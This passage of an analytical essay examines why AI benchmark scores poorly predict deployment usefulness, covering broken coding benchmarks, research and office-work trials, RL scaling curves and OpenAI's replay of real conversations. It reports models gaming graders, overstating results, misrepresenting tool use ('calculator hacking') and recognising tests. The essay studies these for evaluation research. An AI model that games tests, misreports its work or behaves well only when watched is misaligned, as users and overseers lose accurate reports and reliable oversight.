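It is also unclear whether the model trained on beneficial traits became more honest or learned that graders reward honesty, since either would raise its scores. Højmark's method could help distinguish the two. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents claiming that graders reward honesty, and another on documents claiming that they reward confident invention. An honest model should behave much the same in both cases, while a reward-seeking one should start inventing sources after training on the second set.

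## Predicting behaviour in deployment from training and test results

*Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) compares the coding model SWE-2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8 per cent and Astra 89.9. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent and Astra 57.9. Anyone choosing between the models by the older test would have picked SWE-2, which scored less than half as high as Astra on the newer one.

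This surprise may have nothing to do with narrowness, although premise 5 of Sutskever's argument, that test scores overstate usefulness, predicts surprises like it. Most strong models scored close to 90 per cent on the older test, so a better model could not score much higher. Both tests also differ from deployment, where users bring their own tasks. Sutskever told Patel that the gap between test scores and real-world performance was "something that we don't today even understand, what we mean by that".

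### Two coding benchmarks that wore out

For a year and a half, developers used the 500 bug-fixing problems of SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this slow progress was due to limits of the models or flaws in the problems.

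Its check of 138 hard problems found serious faults in about 82 of them, most often tests that were too strict. If no model could pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, which the best models had almost reached.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new option that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such an option and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether bad tests lowered the scores more than memory raised them.

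OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer. Within eight months the best models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on its 731 public tasks. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Human reviewers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken. They thought the main fault was overly lenient tests in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The faults in the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, should mostly make them harder to pass, so a fair score should not have gone much above 75 per cent. The best models may have passed more by guessing what the tests required, or some of the faults may have been milder than the reviewers thought. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI found fewer leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix.

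Faulty benchmarks seem to be common. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, called three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Even a correct test leaves out much of what programmers want. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A score of 60 per cent might mean that maintainers would accept about 30 per cent of the changes. The models, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, weren't given the chance to revise their changes after feedback, as human programmers would be, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

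*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition turned the maintainer's decision into a benchmark in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for the benchmark's successor, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement the developer considers essential.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on unstated requirements. For example, a request may point out a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another part. A thorough programmer would look for the other instance and fix both. By contrast, a Terminal-Bench 4 task that Cognition quotes describes what the hidden tests will check, including the required speed.

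| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

Eight models that had been within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 were 28 points apart on version 2.0. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Kimi K3's scores are evidence against the explanation that Cognition had trained SWE-2 for the old benchmark. SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with additional RL. If that RL had taught it only how to do well on version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on version 2.0, but the lead was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new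 one. It was also 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 did badly against Astra. The gains from the additional RL apparently carried over to the harder tests, and most of SWE-2's weakness was already present in Kimi K3.

Solutions to the new tasks are also larger, touching 67 per cent more files on average. The lower scores therefore reflect harder work as well as more unstated requirements, and the published figures don't separate the two. No one outside Cognition has confirmed that the grading is sound. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the earlier version "Not enough info". Scores on version 2.0 are still rising, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

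### Research and office work

The gap looks wider where success depends on judgement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update showed continued exponential progress on some abilities, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

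Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35 per cent of that method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how slow Sol's own method was. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did not match the paper's method either, though they probably knew the paper.

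This is only one task, and a hard one. The human method was published because it worked, and many capable researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing. The newer models' failure is more informative because they only had to implement an idea that was already available to them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence of rapid progress towards automated research comes from tasks where success is easy to check.

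Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded it as they would an employee's. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Astra might recognise this mistake if someone pointed it out, as most programmers would, so the problem could be its conduct as much as its skill.

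Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, benchmark scores imply time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. I would not rely on these ratios, because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general index of capability, and an hour of a company's messy work isn't equivalent to an hour of a self-contained test.

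### Unpublished physics and open conjectures

Other results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general gap. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Neither memorization nor lenient grading can explain this result.

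In mathematics, AI has gone beyond tests and produced proofs that mathematicians wanted, so in these cases there is no gap between score and usefulness. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

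In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

This evidence rules out a strong version of premise 5, in which high scores come mostly from practice on near-copies of the test, but not a weaker version. The physics problems were well defined, and a proof is either valid or not, so both suit the kind of RL that developers find easiest to set up. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Patel forecasts that progress on this other work will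 follow. Owen and Bye's experiment directly tests one step in that progress, and the models had not yet taken that step in October.

Still, AI seems to be speeding up real research at the leading companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

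### Slow adoption and slow review

Patel's original puzzle was about economic impact, which depends on much more than the model. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise in proportion either. This looks like strong support for premise 5, since the extra code seems to produce little.

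But a perfect coding model could produce the same figures. Suppose that writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and that people spend the rest on design, review and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the new time per release, as a share of the old, is

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

and the team makes 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as many releases. The 36 per cent is invented to fit, but it isn't an implausible share. The study therefore can't tell us whether the code was bad or the reviewers were busy.

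Another cause is that many jobs are worth little until every part is right. If a report must meet ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 90 per cent of the time, it meets all ten in only 35 per cent of reports. If it meets each one 99 per cent of the time, it meets all ten in 90 per cent of reports. A modest improvement in the model can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly matter. Hong and colleagues saw this with basic chart-making, one of their own tasks. They dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

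Slow adoption of AI mostly doesn't affect the results when people judge the work itself, as METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff did. The maintainers found faults in the code they rejected, regardless of how quickly their projects were adopting AI. These judgments are therefore better evidence about models than productivity or employment figures.

### Smooth curves for loss and reward

Developers can forecast one thing well, which is how much pretraining will reduce the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the relationship

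$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times as large requires about 100 times the computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Other researchers have disputed the exact constants, but the curve is smooth enough that a developer can train small models and predict the loss of a large one.

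The loss is an average over all the text, so it doesn't indicate which abilities have improved. It may not track overall ability perfectly either. METR noticed that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, had broken from their trend, but two broad indices of capability had not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as reasoning tokens. If so, two models with the same loss could perform quite differently.

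Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no such clean relationship for RL. A candidate had in fact appeared the month before. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for RL, $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With a stable training recipe, they predicted the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part.

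The ceiling is the most useful number for a forecaster, but it can be very hard to estimate from early results. The table shows two invented runs, both starting at 20 per cent with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 100 per cent and reaches its midpoint at 20,000.

| GPU-hours | Lower ceiling | Higher ceiling |
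|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

The runs end 30 points apart, but after 2,000 GPU-hours the difference between them is so small that ordinary noise would hide it. Extrapolating from the curve is safe only after it has begun to bend.

More importantly for premise 5, Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, so their curve covers new tasks in a familiar environment. Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for environments that were not part of training, and Xi's team found that large gains in one environment could come with gains, losses or almost no change in others. A developer may therefore be able to predict a model's performance quite precisely in the environments it trained in, but only roughly elsewhere.

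### A weighted forecast

Without a law for unfamiliar work, a forecaster can divide deployment into kinds of task, estimate the success rate on each, and weight it by how often users bring that kind:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tasks of kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the model's success rate on them. In this invented example, a fifth of users' tasks resemble the training tasks, and the benchmark contains only tasks of that kind.

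| Kind of task | Share of deployment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Familiar skills in a new setting | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 57% | 69.5% |

A scores higher on the benchmark, 90 to 85, but users would be better off with B. The benchmark also overstates how useful both models are, by 33 points for A and 15.5 for B. If the other two kinds of task stay in the same proportion to each other, A becomes the better choice only when familiar tasks make up more than about 77 per cent of the work. That might well be true for a company that wants a model for one repetitive job, and the narrow model would then be the right choice.

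The forecast weights all failures equally, which real users would not. A program that crashes immediately does less harm than one that only seems to work, or a research report whose author repeated the same experiment until it gave a good result.

### What a forecaster has to know

To fill in such a table, a forecaster needs to know which environments the developer used in training, so they can tell which tasks are familiar to the model. Developers rarely disclose this, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not know either. For example, Cognition built SWE-2 on Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive RL.

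Success rates on unfamiliar work have to come from environments that the developer has kept secret from the people who design training. They need to be secret as well as new, since a team that sees the results will sooner or later build tasks to improve them. Several different environments are much better than many tasks in one. Suppose a forecaster tests a model on 100 tasks and it solves 60. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is about 5 points. But if they come from five environments with 20 tasks each, and results within an environment have a correlation of 0.3, the number of independent tasks they are worth is only

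$$\frac{100}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.3} \approx 15$$

and the standard error is nearly 13 points. That is almost as large as the 15-point difference between models A and B in new settings.

The shares have to come from samples of what users do. A forecaster who guesses them is likely to give too much weight to tasks that are easy to describe and test. Chatbot developers already have the right sample in past conversations.

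### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut off each conversation after a user message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and had another model check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the release, they repeated the check on the new model's real conversations. Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use, so the researchers don't have to estimate how common each kind is.

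For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes and compared them with two simpler forecasts. One came from a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table shows how often replaying conversations predicted the rate more accurately.

| Compared with | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
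|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| No change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

The method worked well in the cases that matter most, where a new model behaves differently from the old one. Over several releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 large changes for which the hard prompts also gave a forecast. The hard prompts got 7 right, about as many as expected by chance. But across all 20 rates for GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming no change. Many of these rates were close to the previous model's, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mainly affected forecasts for the rates that had changed little.

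Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. Without those differences, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the difference they think was mainly responsible, so later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet shown this.

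Sessions that involve tools are harder to replay, since an unreleased model shouldn't send real emails or delete real files. For coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the project's files, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

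Outsiders such as researchers and governments don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The main study used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, which makes them only somewhat helpful.

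All these forecasts concern misbehaviour, whereas premise 5 is about usefulness. The same procedure could forecast how often a model solves the user's problem, or how often it brings back the first bug when a user complains about the second. This would be the most direct test of premise 5. The obstacle is grading, because a model can spot a false claim about a web search more easily than it can tell whether a user's program now does what the user wanted. The method also covers only one reply at a time, though the team saw no clear improvement in preliminary trials with several replies.

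### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also measured how often the model, while working, reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the record | Identified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
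|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME contest problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, usually from obvious signs such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. The last column, which shows how often it thought about being tested without being asked, is more worrying. The model reasoned about the grading in almost a third of its attempts at SWE-bench, an ordinary programming test. Its remark about hidden tests when it added the missing option is an example. A model that works this way may behave differently for a user who has no hidden tests, and you can't tell from the score whether it will.

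This is a serious problem for tests of conduct, because a reward-seeking model of the kind Højmark's team studied would behave well wherever it expects to be graded. Replaying conversations removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, but the researchers still depend on its written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If future models reason less openly, researchers could miss the same misconduct in both the forecast and the later check, and the forecast would then look accurate.

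### Changing tasks and rare failures

Users also change what they ask for. Suppose people come to trust models A and B and bring them harder work, so that the shares of the three kinds of task become 10, 40 and 50 per cent. A's overall success rate falls from 57 to 48 per cent and B's from 69.5 to 63.5 per cent, although neither model has changed. A better model may therefore seem disappointing partly because people give it harder tasks, even though its benchmark score would stay the same.

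Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this, but seasons, news and new kinds of use probably contribute. They think sampling only the most recent conversations would help predict these rates. It would not help when a new ability, such as controlling a user's computer, leads people to make requests they had never made before.

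Random samples usually miss very rare failures. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. If the replay finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to 300 failures daily.

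Sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimated failure rate for this, would make better use of the same effort. Suppose that all failures occur in the 1 per cent of conversations in which the model can delete files, and that 1 in 100,000 of those conversations fails. If half of the million replayed conversations came from this group, the developer should expect about five failures instead of 0.1. But someone has to know in advance which conversations are risky, and that is hardest for a new tool, because no past conversation includes it.
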